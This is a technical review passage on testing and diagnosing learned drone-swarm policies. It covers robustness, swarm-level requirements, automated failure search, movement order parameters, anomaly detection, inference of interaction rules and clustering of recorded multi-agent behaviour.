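Policies that coped with one disturbance to their observations tended to cope with other observation disturbances. The correlations between observation, action and environment disturbances were significantly lower, so a drone swarm that tolerates noisy position data may still fail when its motors respond imperfectly. Li and colleagues call the three kinds uncorrelated, but their statistical test supports only the claim that the correlations are lower.

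They also conclude that robustness to disturbances of all agents does not carry over to a disturbance of one. A swarm might cope when every drone's position data are slightly off, but collide when a single drone's data are badly wrong. The evidence for this is weaker because the statistical result is less decisive and the disturbances of single agents were twice as strong as those of whole teams. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the number of agents disturbed from the effect of the disturbance's strength.

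Good performance in undisturbed tests was associated with robustness to mild disturbances, but the association weakened as disturbances became more severe. Even a test that seems easier can expose a fault. In one quadrotor task, two drones had to reach a shared goal among obstacles. They managed it from their usual starting distance, even with more and larger obstacles. But when they started close to the goal, without the extra obstacles, one drone accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, and both then struggled to settle.

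In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single hyperparameter had a larger effect than switching between the three training algorithms in the study. Code review can miss a bad setting because the line that sets a hyperparameter can be free of errors and still produce a fragile policy. Reviewers also can't rely on a general list of good settings. For example, sharing weights between agents lowered the results on average, but Li and colleagues still recommend it for teams of identical agents, which would include most drone swarms.

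Robustness also kept changing after the score without disturbances had levelled off. Two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training) could therefore pass the same functional tests but respond differently to a disturbance.

### Requirements for a whole swarm

Engineers usually derive their tests from requirements. In the standard process, the V model, they move from requirements to design and implementation, then test the product before deployment. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, argue that this process is unlikely to suit systems with emergent behaviour, because that behaviour comes from the robots' interactions with each other and their surroundings. They add that existing robot safety standards cover individual machines but not the swarm as a whole.

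Their example is a swarm of robots that stores and fetches coats at public events. One requirement is that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any moment. No equivalent rule exists for a single robot. A robot that stops to let another pass is behaving properly, but if a third of the swarm stops at the same time, the cloakroom is blocked. Testing the robots one by one would not reveal this problem.

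AERoS therefore starts from hazards to the whole swarm and sets measurable limits on them, including when some robots have failed. For instance, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10 per cent when a tenth of the swarm loses all communication. Engineers choose behaviours for individual robots that should meet these limits, check the resulting swarm and return to earlier stages when problems appear. Abeywickrama and colleagues still expect everyday use to differ from the tests, and ask engineers to log the differences they can anticipate.

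Learning complicates this process further because engineers do not directly choose how each drone behaves. AERoS adapts earlier guidance on machine learning but focuses by design on emergence, so trained weights need additional checks.

In the search example, a requirement to cover 95 per cent of the site from any launch position would have exposed the wedges before deployment. But nobody would have written that requirement without realising that the launch position might matter.

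### Searching for failures automatically

Automated testing can find failures that nobody has listed in advance. Jung and colleagues' program, SwarmFlawFinder, sends a hostile drone towards a simulated swarm. The hostile drone pushes a swarm member back, chases it, flies between two members or herds the group, without deliberately crashing into any of them. A mission counts as failed if a swarm member crashes into another member or an obstacle, or if the mission takes more than about twice its usual time.

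There are far too many possible approaches to try them all, so the program needs a way to recognise when a test has produced new behaviour. Since code coverage was no help, Jung and colleagues invented a measure called the degree of causal contribution. The program reruns the mission with one object missing, which may be the hostile drone, an obstacle or another member of the swarm, and measures how far this moves a given drone from its original position. It repeats this for every object. If removing object *i* moves the drone by a distance Δ<sub>*i*</sub>, the contribution of that object is

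*C*<sub>*i*</sub> = Δ<sub>*i*</sub> / (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>*n*</sub>)

Suppose that removing the hostile drone moves a swarm member by 60 centimetres, removing an obstacle moves it by 30, and removing a neighbour moves it by 10. The contributions are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. (They would be the same if the distances were 6, 3 and 1 centimetres, so the measure shows what a drone responds to but not how strongly.)

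The program tracks these percentages throughout a mission. If their pattern differs enough from all earlier patterns, it tries a similar test next. Otherwise, it makes a larger change to the test. In 24 hours on each of the four algorithms, it found 4,684 failed runs, which Jung and colleagues reduced to 42 distinct flaws with 15 root causes. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42. A version without the causal measure found only 23 of them in the same time.

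In one crash, a hostile drone pushed the swarm's leader towards another member, which then hit a wall. The leader's causal contributions showed no influence from the other members, even when they were very close. Jung and colleagues checked the source code and found no instructions for the leader to avoid other members. The developers had assumed that the leader would always fly ahead. The researchers fixed the flaw by reusing code that the other drones already had.

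Other repairs were also short. In one search algorithm, the swarm could assign a task to a crashed drone and wait for it indefinitely. Changing 10 lines let the swarm take the task back. Each repair removed the flaw it targeted, but some conflicted when combined. In one algorithm, instructions to wait for slower drones conflicted with a stronger reaction to obstacles, and the swarm tended to get stuck until the team adjusted two settings.

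The search for failures and the causal measure should both work on learned policies, though Jung and colleagues did not test this. The program needs only the drones' positions in runs with and without each object, so nobody has to read the policy. Engineers would have to remove objects carefully, though. A policy that always had six neighbours in training might react strangely to an empty place in its observation, and that reaction could be mistaken for the missing neighbour's influence. Engineers would also have to choose what to vary. SwarmFlawFinder varies the hostile drone's starting point and tactics, so it would not have moved the launch pad in the search example.

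If a learned leader ignored its neighbours, the same measure could reveal it, but engineers would find no missing instructions in the code. They would have to look for the reason in the weights or the training. They could add a hand-written safety filter to override dangerous commands, or retrain the policy. Retraining might alter behaviour unrelated to the leader, so they would then need to repeat the other tests.

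## Statistical models of how the swarm moves

Physicists and biologists who study flocks of birds can't read the rule a starling follows, so they work from the birds' movements alone, much as SwarmFlawFinder works from drones' positions. They record where each bird flies, summarise the flock in a few numbers and look for a simple rule of motion that would produce the same flight. A learned drone swarm can be studied the same way, whatever the design of its neural network, because the analysis never uses the network.

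People who take this view also expect swarms to be simpler than they look. Eight drones have 48 coordinates of position and velocity. *Swarm Modelling with Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Hansen, Brunton and Song, 2022) points out that describing a swarm's collective movement often takes far fewer numbers. If that is true of a misbehaving swarm, engineers can describe its movement with a few measures, detect when those measures leave their normal range, and infer the rule behind the movement.

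### Describing the movement

Physicists call a number that summarises the state of a whole swarm an order parameter. The usual one for flocks is polarisation, which measures how far headings agree. Let *u*<sub>*i*</sub> be the velocity of drone *i*, scaled to a length of 1. For *N* drones,

*P* = (1/*N*) |*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u*<sub>*N*</sub>|

*P* is 1 when all the drones fly in the same direction and 0 when their headings cancel out.

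In the search example, suppose the eight drones leave the central launch pad 45 degrees apart. For each drone, another flies in the opposite direction, so the eight velocities sum to zero and *P* = 0. An engineer who reads low polarisation as disorder would wrongly conclude that this highly organised movement has no pattern.

A radial measure reveals the pattern. Let *e*<sub>*i*</sub> be a vector of length 1 that points from the centre towards drone *i*. Then

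*R* = (1/*N*) (*u*<sub>1</sub>·*e*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>·*e*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u*<sub>*N*</sub>·*e*<sub>*N*</sub>)

Each product is 1 if the drone flies straight outwards, −1 if it flies straight inwards, and 0 if it flies sideways. All eight drones fly outwards, so *R* = 1.

Once the drones reach the perimeter and begin to circle, *R* drops to 0. Hansen and colleagues pair polarisation with a measure of rotation, which they call angular momentum. A simplified version is

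*M* = (1/*N*) |*e*<sub>1</sub> × *u*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> × *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *e*<sub>*N*</sub> × *u*<sub>*N*</sub>|

which is 1 when every drone circles the centre in the same direction. (Their version gives more weight to drones that are fast or far from the centre.) The table applies all three measures to eight evenly spaced drones, treating the perimeter as a circle.

| Movement | *P* | *R* | *M* |
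|---|---|---|---|
| All fly north | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All fly outwards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All circle clockwise | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbours circle in opposite directions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The motion in the last row is as orderly as in the others, yet all three measures are zero. The zero polarisation is a faint clue, because eight drones with random headings would average about 0.3, but few people would take an unusually low value as a sign of order.

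Measures of position, such as the average distance from each drone to its nearest neighbour, can fill this gap. While the drones fly outwards, this average is 0.77 times their distance from the pad, so it grows steadily and then levels off at the perimeter. *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors* (Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert, 2022) combines it with seven other measures, including the swarm's centre of mass, its local density and the distance from the centre of mass to the farthest member. In a test on 100 pairs of simulated swarms with the same controller and 100 pairs with different controllers, all eight measures differed more between swarms with different controllers, though some separated the two kinds of pair better than others.

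The choice of centre also matters. Suppose that in the original tests the drones fanned out evenly over a half-circle from a pad at the edge of the site. *R* was 1 when measured from the launch pad, as in the field, but it started at about −0.64 when measured from the centre of the site, because most of the drones were flying inwards. An engineer who used only the pad as the centre would find no difference in *R* between the tests and the field.

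### Detecting a departure from normal flight

To decide whether a value of *R* is unusual, engineers need to know how much *R* varies in normal flights. They can simulate 999 flights, calculate *R* over the first 20 seconds of each, and do the same for a field flight. If the field flight comes from the same distribution, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the highest value. Each flight counts as one observation. A drone that reports its position 100 times a second produces 2,000 positions in 20 seconds, but each is almost the same as the one before, so they carry much less information than 2,000 separate flights.

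Using more measures increases the number of false alarms. If each of eight independent measures raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal flights, at least one will do so in 7.7 per cent of them (1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>). Checking each measure separately can also miss unusual combinations. Suppose that drones in normal flights keep farther apart when they fly faster, with a correlation of 0.9 between speed and spacing. In one field flight, speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and spacing is 1.5 below. Neither value is remarkable, but drones that fly fast and close together are. A standard way to measure this is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the two values in standard deviations and *c* is their correlation, then

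*D*<sup>2</sup> = (*z*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2*c* *z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>) / (1 − *c*<sup>2</sup>)

For this flight, *D*<sup>2</sup> is 45. If the measures follow a normal distribution, 1 per cent of ordinary flights have a *D*<sup>2</sup> above 9.2. If both values had been 1.5 standard deviations above average, *D*<sup>2</sup> would have been 2.4.

An alarm means only that a flight differs from the baseline. If the baseline comes from launches at the edge of the site, even a policy that searches perfectly from the centre would trigger an alarm. Engineers can learn more by building a second baseline from simulated flights with the launch pad at the centre. If the field flights fall within that baseline, the policy produces the same movement in simulation, so real wind or faulty sensors aren't needed to explain it. If the field flights fall outside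 both baselines, a difference between the simulator and the real world becomes more likely.

Another kind of fault metric compares each robot with the rest of its swarm. It needs no simulator and works well for a damaged motor, because only the damaged drone drifts. It works poorly for a fault in shared weights. In the search example, all eight drones fly to the perimeter, so none stands out.

A baseline built for one swarm may not suit another with a different speed or spacing. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Detection and Learning of Unexpected Behaviors of Systems of Dynamical Systems* (2017) addresses this with similitude theory, which combines variables into quantities without units. Swarms should behave similarly when these quantities are equal. One such quantity is a drone's speed times its reaction delay, divided by the spacing between drones. At 2 metres per second, with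 a delay of 0.1 seconds and a spacing of 1 metre, it equals 0.2. Doubling both the speed and the spacing leaves it at 0.2, so if one of these swarms starts to sway, the other probably will too.

The Air Force project simulated drones that monitor a plume and try to keep their information about it as current as possible. The undesirable behaviours it simulated included leaving a facility without coverage and forming an unwanted group of four drones. Its algorithms learn the boundaries between kinds of behaviour. A central controller could then measure how close a swarm is to a boundary and give the drones a different policy before they cross it. The Air Force Research Laboratory report adds a simplified model with a small number of discrete states. According to the report, this model needs two orders of magnitude less computation than a more traditional approach. These methods all depend on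 someone having already identified which behaviours are undesirable.

### Inferring the interaction rule

An interaction rule describes how one drone's motion depends on the positions and motions of the others. Researchers used to choose a formula for it in advance and fit a few constants. Lu, Maggioni and colleagues (2019), in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data*, leave its shape open. In their simplest model, the velocity of agent *i* is

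*v*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*r*<sub>*ij*</sub>) (*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and *x*<sub>*j*</sub> are positions and *r*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the distance between the two agents. The unknown function *f* is positive at distances where agents attract each other and negative where they repel.

Nobody can observe *f* directly, because each drone's velocity combines the influence of all its neighbours. Suppose three drones are in a line at 0, 1 and 3 metres, with velocities of 0, 0.2 and −0.2 metres per second. One rule that fits is *f*(1) = −0.6, *f*(2) = 0 and *f*(3) = 0.2. Under this rule, the first drone stays still because the nearer neighbour pushes it away as hard as the farther one pulls it. But *f*(1) = 0, *f*(2) = 0.3 and *f*(3) = 0 fits equally well, and under that rule neither neighbour affects the first drone.

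A second observation can distinguish these rules. If the drones are at 0, 1 and 2 metres, the drone at 0 will move away from the others at 0.2 metres per second under the first rule and towards them at the same speed under the alternative.

Lu and colleagues' method does this with thousands of observations at once. It divides the range of distances into short intervals and represents *f* as a flat or sloping line segment on each. These segments are the basis functions, and each has an unknown coefficient. Every observed velocity then gives a linear equation in those coefficients. The computer chooses the coefficients that minimise

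*E*(*f*) = average of |observed velocity − velocity predicted by *f*|<sup>2</sup>

over all agents, times and recordings. This is ordinary least squares, and the final system of equations has one unknown per coefficient however many observations go into it.

Assuming that *f* depends only on distance greatly reduces the data needed. Without this assumption, the computer would have to learn how velocities depend on every coordinate of every agent. Lu and colleagues consider that useless in practice beyond about 20 coordinates, and eight drones in three dimensions have 24. With the assumption, the unknown is a function of one variable. Lu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with more data as fast as it would if *f* could be measured directly, and that the number of agents doesn't affect this rate.

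The proof requires *f* to be bounded, to change smoothly and to have a limited range. It also requires what Lu and colleagues call the coercivity condition. For some constant *c* above zero, every candidate function *f* must satisfy

*c* × average of |*f*(*r*) *r*|<sup>2</sup> ≤ average of |(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*r*<sub>*ij*</sub>) (*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)|<sup>2</sup>

The left side measures the size of the function, and the right side measures the velocities it produces, so the condition excludes sizeable functions that produce no motion. In the example of three drones, the two rules differ by −0.6 at 1 metre, −0.3 at 2 metres and 0.2 at 3 metres. That difference produces zero velocity for all three drones in the first observation, so that observation couldn't separate the rules. Lu and colleagues proved that the condition holds for one class of random starting positions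 observed at a single moment. Their simulations suggest that it holds more widely, but they don't expect it to always hold.

### Errors in the rule and in the predicted flight

Lu and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems whose true rules they knew. One had seven particles that repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other farther away, like atoms. From 200 short recordings with 91 observations each, the method recovered *f* with an error of 6.6 per cent. From 20 longer recordings with 4,991 observations each, the error was 7.2 per cent, despite more than five times as many observations in total. The particles settle quickly into a fixed arrangement, so later observations repeat the same distances. A single recording was not enough at any length the researchers tried.

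For drones, this favours many short flights from varied starting positions over one long flight in formation. Engineers who own the simulator can produce such flights easily. But adding recordings reduces the error only gradually. In the particle system, ten times as many would cut it by a little over half.

These percentages give more weight to distances that occur often. At distances that never occur, the data contain no information about *f*. In a simulated swarm of nine prey and one predator, the agents kept apart, so the method could not recover the rule at very short range. It would have the same problem with drones that avoid collisions well, and those short distances matter most for explaining a crash.

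Nobody knows the true rule of a learned swarm, so engineers can't calculate the error in *f*. They can still test *f* by simulating a recorded flight from the same starting positions and measuring how far the simulated drones stray from the recorded paths. Lu and colleagues ran this test on the period used in fitting and on a later period, from both old and new starting positions. With the seven particles, the average error from new starting positions was 0.0016 in the fitted period and 0.017 later, even though the later period extended to 50 times the length of the original one. In a simulation of people influencing one another's opinions, *f* was off by 16 per cent, but the predictions still gave the right number of opinion clusters in the right places.

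They also used rules learned from small groups to predict groups four times as large. This worked for the particles, with an average error of 0.062, but much less well for the predator and prey. Their average error rose from 0.038 to 0.42 in the fitted period, and from 0.095 to 3.1 afterwards, when the prey had started within 1.5 units of the centre. A rule that predicts eight drones accurately may therefore fail for 32.

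### Fitting a rule to a learned policy

Real drones have momentum, so a neighbour's influence changes their acceleration rather than their velocity. Lu and colleagues cover this case with a second model:

*m*<sub>*i*</sub> × acceleration = *F*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [*f*<sub>E</sub>(*r*<sub>*ij*</sub>) (*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *f*<sub>A</sub>(*r*<sub>*ij*</sub>) (*v*<sub>*j*</sub> − *v*<sub>*i*</sub>)]

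Here *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the agent's mass. The function *f*<sub>E</sub> covers attraction and repulsion, *f*<sub>A</sub> covers the tendency to match a neighbour's velocity, and *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is every influence on the agent that doesn't come from its neighbours.

This model can be harder to fit. In a version of the predator and prey system with momentum, the fitted function for the prey's effect on the predator was off by 71 per cent. But comparing models can show whether a policy makes drones respond to their neighbours' positions or to their velocities. When Lu and colleagues simulated agents that only matched velocities, the fitted *f*<sub>A</sub> had a size of 27.6 and *f*<sub>E</sub> a size of 0.024. When the agents only attracted and repelled each other, the result was less clear, because *f*<sub>A</sub> had a size of 6.5 when it should have been zero, compared with 18.8 for *f*<sub>E</sub>.

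The same approach can show whether a model needs momentum. For agents without momentum, the model without it had an average prediction error of 0.01, compared with 1.6 for the model with it. For agents with momentum, the errors were 1.7 for the model without it and 0.2 for the model with it.

None of these tests involved drones or neural networks, and a learned policy can break the method's assumptions in several ways. Lu and colleagues treat *F*<sub>*i*</sub> as known, but in a learned swarm it includes the pull of a goal or a boundary, which is part of what engineers want to discover. If they leave that pull out, least squares will attribute its effects to the neighbours. Drones flying away from their launch pad would then appear to repel one another, because different rules can produce the same movement.

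A policy may also respond to something other than distance. The fitted *f* for the policy that dodges when a neighbour is less than 1 second from collision would become repulsive at a greater distance in fast flights than in slow ones, while for the policy that dodges at 1 metre, the distance would be about the same in both. Engineers can check for this by fitting *f* separately to slow and fast flights. If the two fits differ, the policy's response doesn't depend on distance alone.

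The sum over all neighbours can cause a similar problem. Each drone in *LEARN* observes only its two nearest neighbours, so its response to a drone 2 metres away depends on whether two others are closer. A fitted *f* would average over these cases. In a denser swarm, two others would be closer more often, so the average would change even though the weights had not. Fitting *f* at two densities would reveal this.

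Measurement error is another problem outside the simulator. Lu and colleagues added random errors of up to 10 per cent to the positions and velocities, and the fitted rules barely changed. But they supplied the velocities separately rather than calculating them from the noisy positions, which would have amplified the noise. If a tracking system records positions every 0.1 seconds with a typical error of 5 centimetres, the velocity calculated from two successive positions has a typical error of 0.7 metres per second, which could hide most of the movement of a slow swarm. Calculating acceleration from those velocities makes the error even larger.

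### Working from density alone

Sometimes a camera can show how thickly a swarm covers an area but can't follow individual members. Mavridis, Tirumalai and Baras (2021), in *Learning Swarm Interaction Dynamics from Density Evolution*, infer a rule from this density alone. To make up for the missing information, they assume much more about the rule. They use a version of the Cucker–Smale model, a standard description of flocking in which each agent adjusts its velocity towards the velocities of the others:

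acceleration of agent *i* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *g*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>) (*v*<sub>*j*</sub> − *v*<sub>*i*</sub>)

In one dimension and far from any boundary, the influence *g* is (*k*/*λ*)*e*<sup>−*λr*</sup>, where *r* is the distance between two agents. The only unknowns are *k*, which scales the influence, and *λ*, which sets how quickly it fades with distance. With *k* = 4 and *λ* = 1, the influence is 4 at zero distance and about 1.5 at a distance of 1.

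For a very large swarm, these equations become equations for the density and momentum of a fluid. The method starts with guessed values of *k* and *λ*, calculates how the density would change, compares the result with the observed density and adjusts the values. In a one-dimensional simulation with true values of 4 and 1, the estimates were 3.99 and 0.99 after 11 rounds, despite noise in the data. The estimates were similarly close in two dimensions, but that test was easier because the researchers generated the observed density with the same fluid equations they used for fitting.

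Mavridis and colleagues also tried data from agents that followed a different formula for *g*. In one dimension, the fitted curve resembled the true one without matching it, but the error in the density was negligible. They acknowledge that incorrect values of *k* and *λ* can also fit the density. A close match to the density is therefore weaker evidence for the rule than a close match to individual paths would be.

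The fluid equations make sense for thousands of agents. The one-dimensional test divided space into about 100 cells, and eight drones would leave more than 90 of them empty. Density also omits the direction of flight. A large swarm spread evenly around the perimeter of a site would have the same density whether it was circling or hovering.

The assumed model also can't describe a swarm that turns towards a goal together, because influence is mutual and the swarm's average velocity therefore never changes. The agents' velocities in the model become more alike over time, whereas the drones in the search example fly steadily apart. For a learned swarm of that size, using density would be a last resort when individual tracks are unavailable.

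### Splitting the motion into modes

Hansen and colleagues assume neither a formula nor a dependence on distance. Their method, swarmDMD, adapts dynamic mode decomposition, a technique from the study of fluids that approximates complicated motion with a linear model. It predicts the next positions from the current ones:

*x*<sub>next</sub> = *x*<sub>now</sub> + *K* *y*<sub>now</sub>

The list *x* contains every agent's position, and *y* contains measurements such as velocities, headings and the distances between agents. *K* is a table of numbers that converts these measurements into each agent's next step.

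To find *K*, the method first puts the measurements from every moment of a recording into one table. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits this table into patterns called modes and ranks them by size. Hansen and colleagues kept the eight largest modes and fitted *K* to those. In the search example, one mode would describe all the distances during the outward flight, because they grow in the same proportion.

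Tests of swarmDMD used simulated swarms that follow the Vicsek model, in which each agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. Distances between agents gave the best results of the measurements tried. The method reproduced the 5 seconds used for fitting almost perfectly, with average position errors below 0.0001 when the agents' headings had no random variation. Beyond those 5 seconds, predictions of individual headings became inaccurate much sooner than predictions of whole-swarm measures such as polarisation, which is how closely the agents' headings align. In the simulation where agents responded only to close neighbours, the heading error exceeded 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) after 1.3 seconds, while the error in polarisation stayed below 0.1 for 3.7 seconds. In a simulation of agents circling together, the heading error was above 0.1 radians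 from the start of the prediction, but polarisation stayed accurate for 9 seconds.

Engineers could use a model like this to predict when a swarm's polarisation is about to leave its normal range, even if it can't predict where each drone will go. It is much less useful for finding out what the drones respond to. If *y* holds the distance from each of 50 agents to the other 49, *K* has 245,000 entries, while 5 seconds of recording contain only about 5,000 changes of position. Many different tables could therefore fit the same recording, and keeping eight modes selects one of them. A linear model also can't represent a sudden change, such as a drone that ignores a neighbour until it comes within 1 metre. Unlike Lu and colleagues' *f*, *K* can't be used for a swarm of another size, because it has a row for each agent's coordinates.

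A version of the model that used only the distances between drones would fail on the search example. When the drones circle the perimeter at even spacing, those distances stop changing, so the model would predict the same step every time and each drone's predicted path would be a straight line.

### Extracting a readable controller

Alharthi and colleagues look for a short program that makes a simulated swarm move like the observed one. The program is a behaviour tree, a format that game and robot designers use to organise actions. Each tree carries out three actions in order, chosen from a list of nine that includes moving towards neighbours, moving away from them, avoiding collisions, moving at random and heading south-east. An engineer can read the tree directly, which isn't true of *K* or of a neural network.

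An evolutionary algorithm searches for the tree. It starts with 50 random trees and runs each on 20 simulated agents for 100 seconds. It calculates the eight measures of movement for each run and compares them with those of the observed swarm. The algorithm keeps the three best trees, mixes and alters the others, and repeats the process for 30 generations. A method called Turing Learning instead trains a classifier to compare the simulated and observed swarms.

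The researchers tested the method on 100 randomly generated trees and recovered 75 exactly. Another 18 results were at least 50% similar to the original tree, and every result shared at least one action with it. The tests used trajectories from the simulator rather than the video mentioned in the title, so they avoided the difficulty of tracking agents in real footage.

This success is partly due to the small number of possible trees. Filling three places from nine actions gives at most 729 trees, while 30 generations of 50 trees involve up to 1,500 trials, so a computer could have tried every tree in less time. The evolutionary search becomes worthwhile for longer trees, which the researchers also tested. With six places to fill, there are 531,441 possible trees.

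The observed swarms also used the same nine actions as the search, so a correct answer always existed. Those actions may not be able to describe a neural network policy. In the search example, the list contains an action for moving away from neighbours but none for moving away from a launch pad or towards a boundary, so the algorithm would probably choose moving away from neighbours whatever the drones were responding to. Engineers could check for this by first finding out how much the measures differ between two runs of the same tree. If the difference between the best tree's measures and the swarm's is much larger, the tree doesn't reproduce the flight and its actions describe the policy poorly.

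## Sorting and comparing recorded behaviour

If half the flights used to fit a rule show one behaviour and half another, the rule describes an average that may match neither. Engineers who take a second view of diagnosis therefore establish what the swarm does, how often, in which conditions, and when in training the behaviour began before they look for a mechanism. Averages can hide these details. The search swarm's average coverage of 71 per cent could mean that every flight covers about that much ground, or that two flights in three cover 96 per cent and the third covers 21.

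### A code for the team and one for each agent

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA), a program that sorts recordings of several agents without access to their policies, rewards or training method. Its input is a set of trajectories, each listing the state of the environment and every agent's action at each moment of one episode.

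1. A network called the joint encoder reads a whole trajectory and condenses it into a joint code, four or eight numbers that stand for the behaviour of the team.
2. A local encoder reads the same trajectory and produces a separate code for each agent.
3. A decoder receives the state at one moment and one agent's local code, and predicts that agent's action.
4. Training adjusts all these networks together to raise the score *J*:

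*J* = log-probability of the recorded actions − *β*(*D*<sub>local</sub> + *D*<sub>joint</sub>)

The first term rewards codes that allow accurate predictions. *D*<sub>local</sub> measures how far the agents' codes stray from what the joint code predicts, which links the two levels. *D*<sub>joint</sub> measures how far the joint codes stray from a pattern of eight clusters, which encourages trajectories to form groups. The small number *β* sets the weight of both penalties. After training, researchers plot the codes in two dimensions and watch the trajectories whose codes lie close together.

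In a simple test, three agents earned reward for reaching any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar rewards, but the agents had gone to different hills. The joint codes separated the two runs, and the local codes showed that only one of the agents had behaved the same way in both.

A version of MOHBA with only a joint code grouped the trajectories about as tightly as the full version, but it predicted the agents' actions much less accurately, with an error of 6.9 against 1.3. It also made it harder to see which agents had changed.

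### Running figures and hide-and-seek

Omidshafiei and colleagues then tried MOHBA on control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one task, one agent drove the back leg of a running figure called HalfCheetah and another drove the front leg. The data contained 100,000 trajectories from 30 training runs. In one cluster, the figure bounced along with its body arched up, and in another it ran low with its body arched down. The back-leg codes for these two examples were close together, but the front-leg codes were far apart. This matched the video frames, where the back leg moved in much the same way in both.

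In another task, four agents each controlled one leg of a simulated ant. In one cluster of ants with middling rewards, a single leg had learned to walk reasonably well while the other three stayed still. An investigator who suspects lazy agents could look for clusters like this.

The hide-and-seek test used policies trained by OpenAI, which had published checkpoints from the game in which seekers learned to ride boxes, with labels such as "fort building" and "ramp use". Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 games from each of four checkpoints, shuffled them and trained MOHBA without the labels. Judged by eye, the clusters on the resulting plots corresponded well to OpenAI's labels. Fort building and ramp defence were slightly closer to each other than ramp use and ramp defence were, even though ramp use had appeared between them in training. The researchers suggest this is because fort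 building and ramp defence both keep seekers from finding the hiders easily.

MOHBA might still fail on the search example. Its decoder receives the current state, so a code needs to contain only information that the state doesn't provide. Every dataset in the paper mixed several policies, which could act differently in the same state, but the search drones use the same learned weights in the tests and in the field. If the recorded state includes the position of the launch pad, a decoder could predict both kinds of flight without using the codes, and the flights might all end up in one cluster.

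*Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly aims to sort trajectories by the policy that produced them. This would help when some drones in a fleet carry old weights. To sort the flights of a single policy, engineers need codes or measures that describe the movement itself.

### Finding when a behaviour began

Comparing checkpoints suits MOHBA better, because the weights change between them. In a two-agent game, Omidshafiei and colleagues saved trajectories at regular intervals during 50 training runs. Each agent could enter region A or region B, and the pair earned the same reward for every combination except both being in B. In one run the pair settled on a combination and kept it. In another, the joint code jumped back and forth between two clusters. The local codes showed that the jumps came from one agent, which kept changing its preferred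 region while its partner kept the same one. Both combinations earned the same reward, so the reward curve might not have shown the change.

To find out when the unsearched wedges first appeared, engineers would have to load the search swarm's saved checkpoints into the simulator and fly each one from a central pad. Trajectories saved during training would not show this, because every training launch was from the edge. If early checkpoints searched the interior and later ones did not, the engineers could look at what the swarm was learning around the time of the change. If every checkpoint that could fly went to the perimeter, the swarm did not pick up the habit late in training.

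This requires saved checkpoints. Omidshafiei and colleagues list storage as a limitation of their method, which needs large sets of trajectories. They suggest saving new trajectories only when behaviour departs from the known clusters, but this could discard the first faint signs of a change.

### Categories that depend on the method

Later work has applied learned codes to real robot swarms. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots. Each robot had one sensor to detect a robot ahead and followed a simple rule with four adjustable speeds. The researchers trained a network on 6,000 videos to give similar codes to altered copies of one video and different codes to different videos. The codes were better than five hand-made measures at grouping circling and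 dispersing swarms, and equally good at grouping swarms that gathered in a cluster.

The alterations affect what the codes leave out. Mattson and colleagues cropped, rotated and mirrored the videos, so clockwise and anticlockwise circling should have nearly the same codes. Cropping may also obscure how close a swarm is to the edge of its arena, which would be a serious loss in the search example.

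Some categories of behaviour were artefacts of the simulator. With a simulator calibrated against the real robots, the researchers reproduced 20 of 30 discovered behaviours on the real robots at the first attempt, and 27 within three. With an uncalibrated one, they reproduced only 4 of 18 at the first attempt and 5 within three. Wall-following and milling (a loose circling around the middle of the group) appeared only in the uncalibrated simulator and never worked on the real robots. Wall-following relied on robots sliding along the walls without friction. According to *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023), milling was the only new behaviour among the six in an earlier clustering study of similarly simple robots.

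The number of categories is also partly a choice. *Learning from the Test* (2026) clustered a trained agent's trajectories from fault-triggering starting states into patterns. Loosening the limit on how much two trajectories in a cluster could differ reduced the number of patterns. For a simulated walking figure, even the loosest of three limits left hundreds. So a count of a swarm's behaviours means little without the clustering setting used to produce it.

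### Summaries for people

Someone still has to interpret the sorted recordings, and a diagram of who did what, and in which order, can help. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes a program that reduces each agent's trajectory to a list of completed tasks, then merges the lists into a Hasse diagram, whose arrows run from earlier tasks to later ones.

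Suppose drone 1 maps a north field, drone 2 maps a south field, and the two then lift a beam together. The diagram has an arrow from each mapping task to the lift, which is labelled with both drones' names. It has no arrow between the mapping tasks because neither drone's list shows which task finished first.

The program also uses diagrams of many episodes to answer three kinds of question: when agents do a task, why they don't do it in given conditions, and what they do next. It uses "must" in a condition if the order of tasks is known and "may" if it isn't. These answers describe patterns in recorded episodes, so "Task B may need to be completed" doesn't mean that anyone has tested the effect of changing task B.

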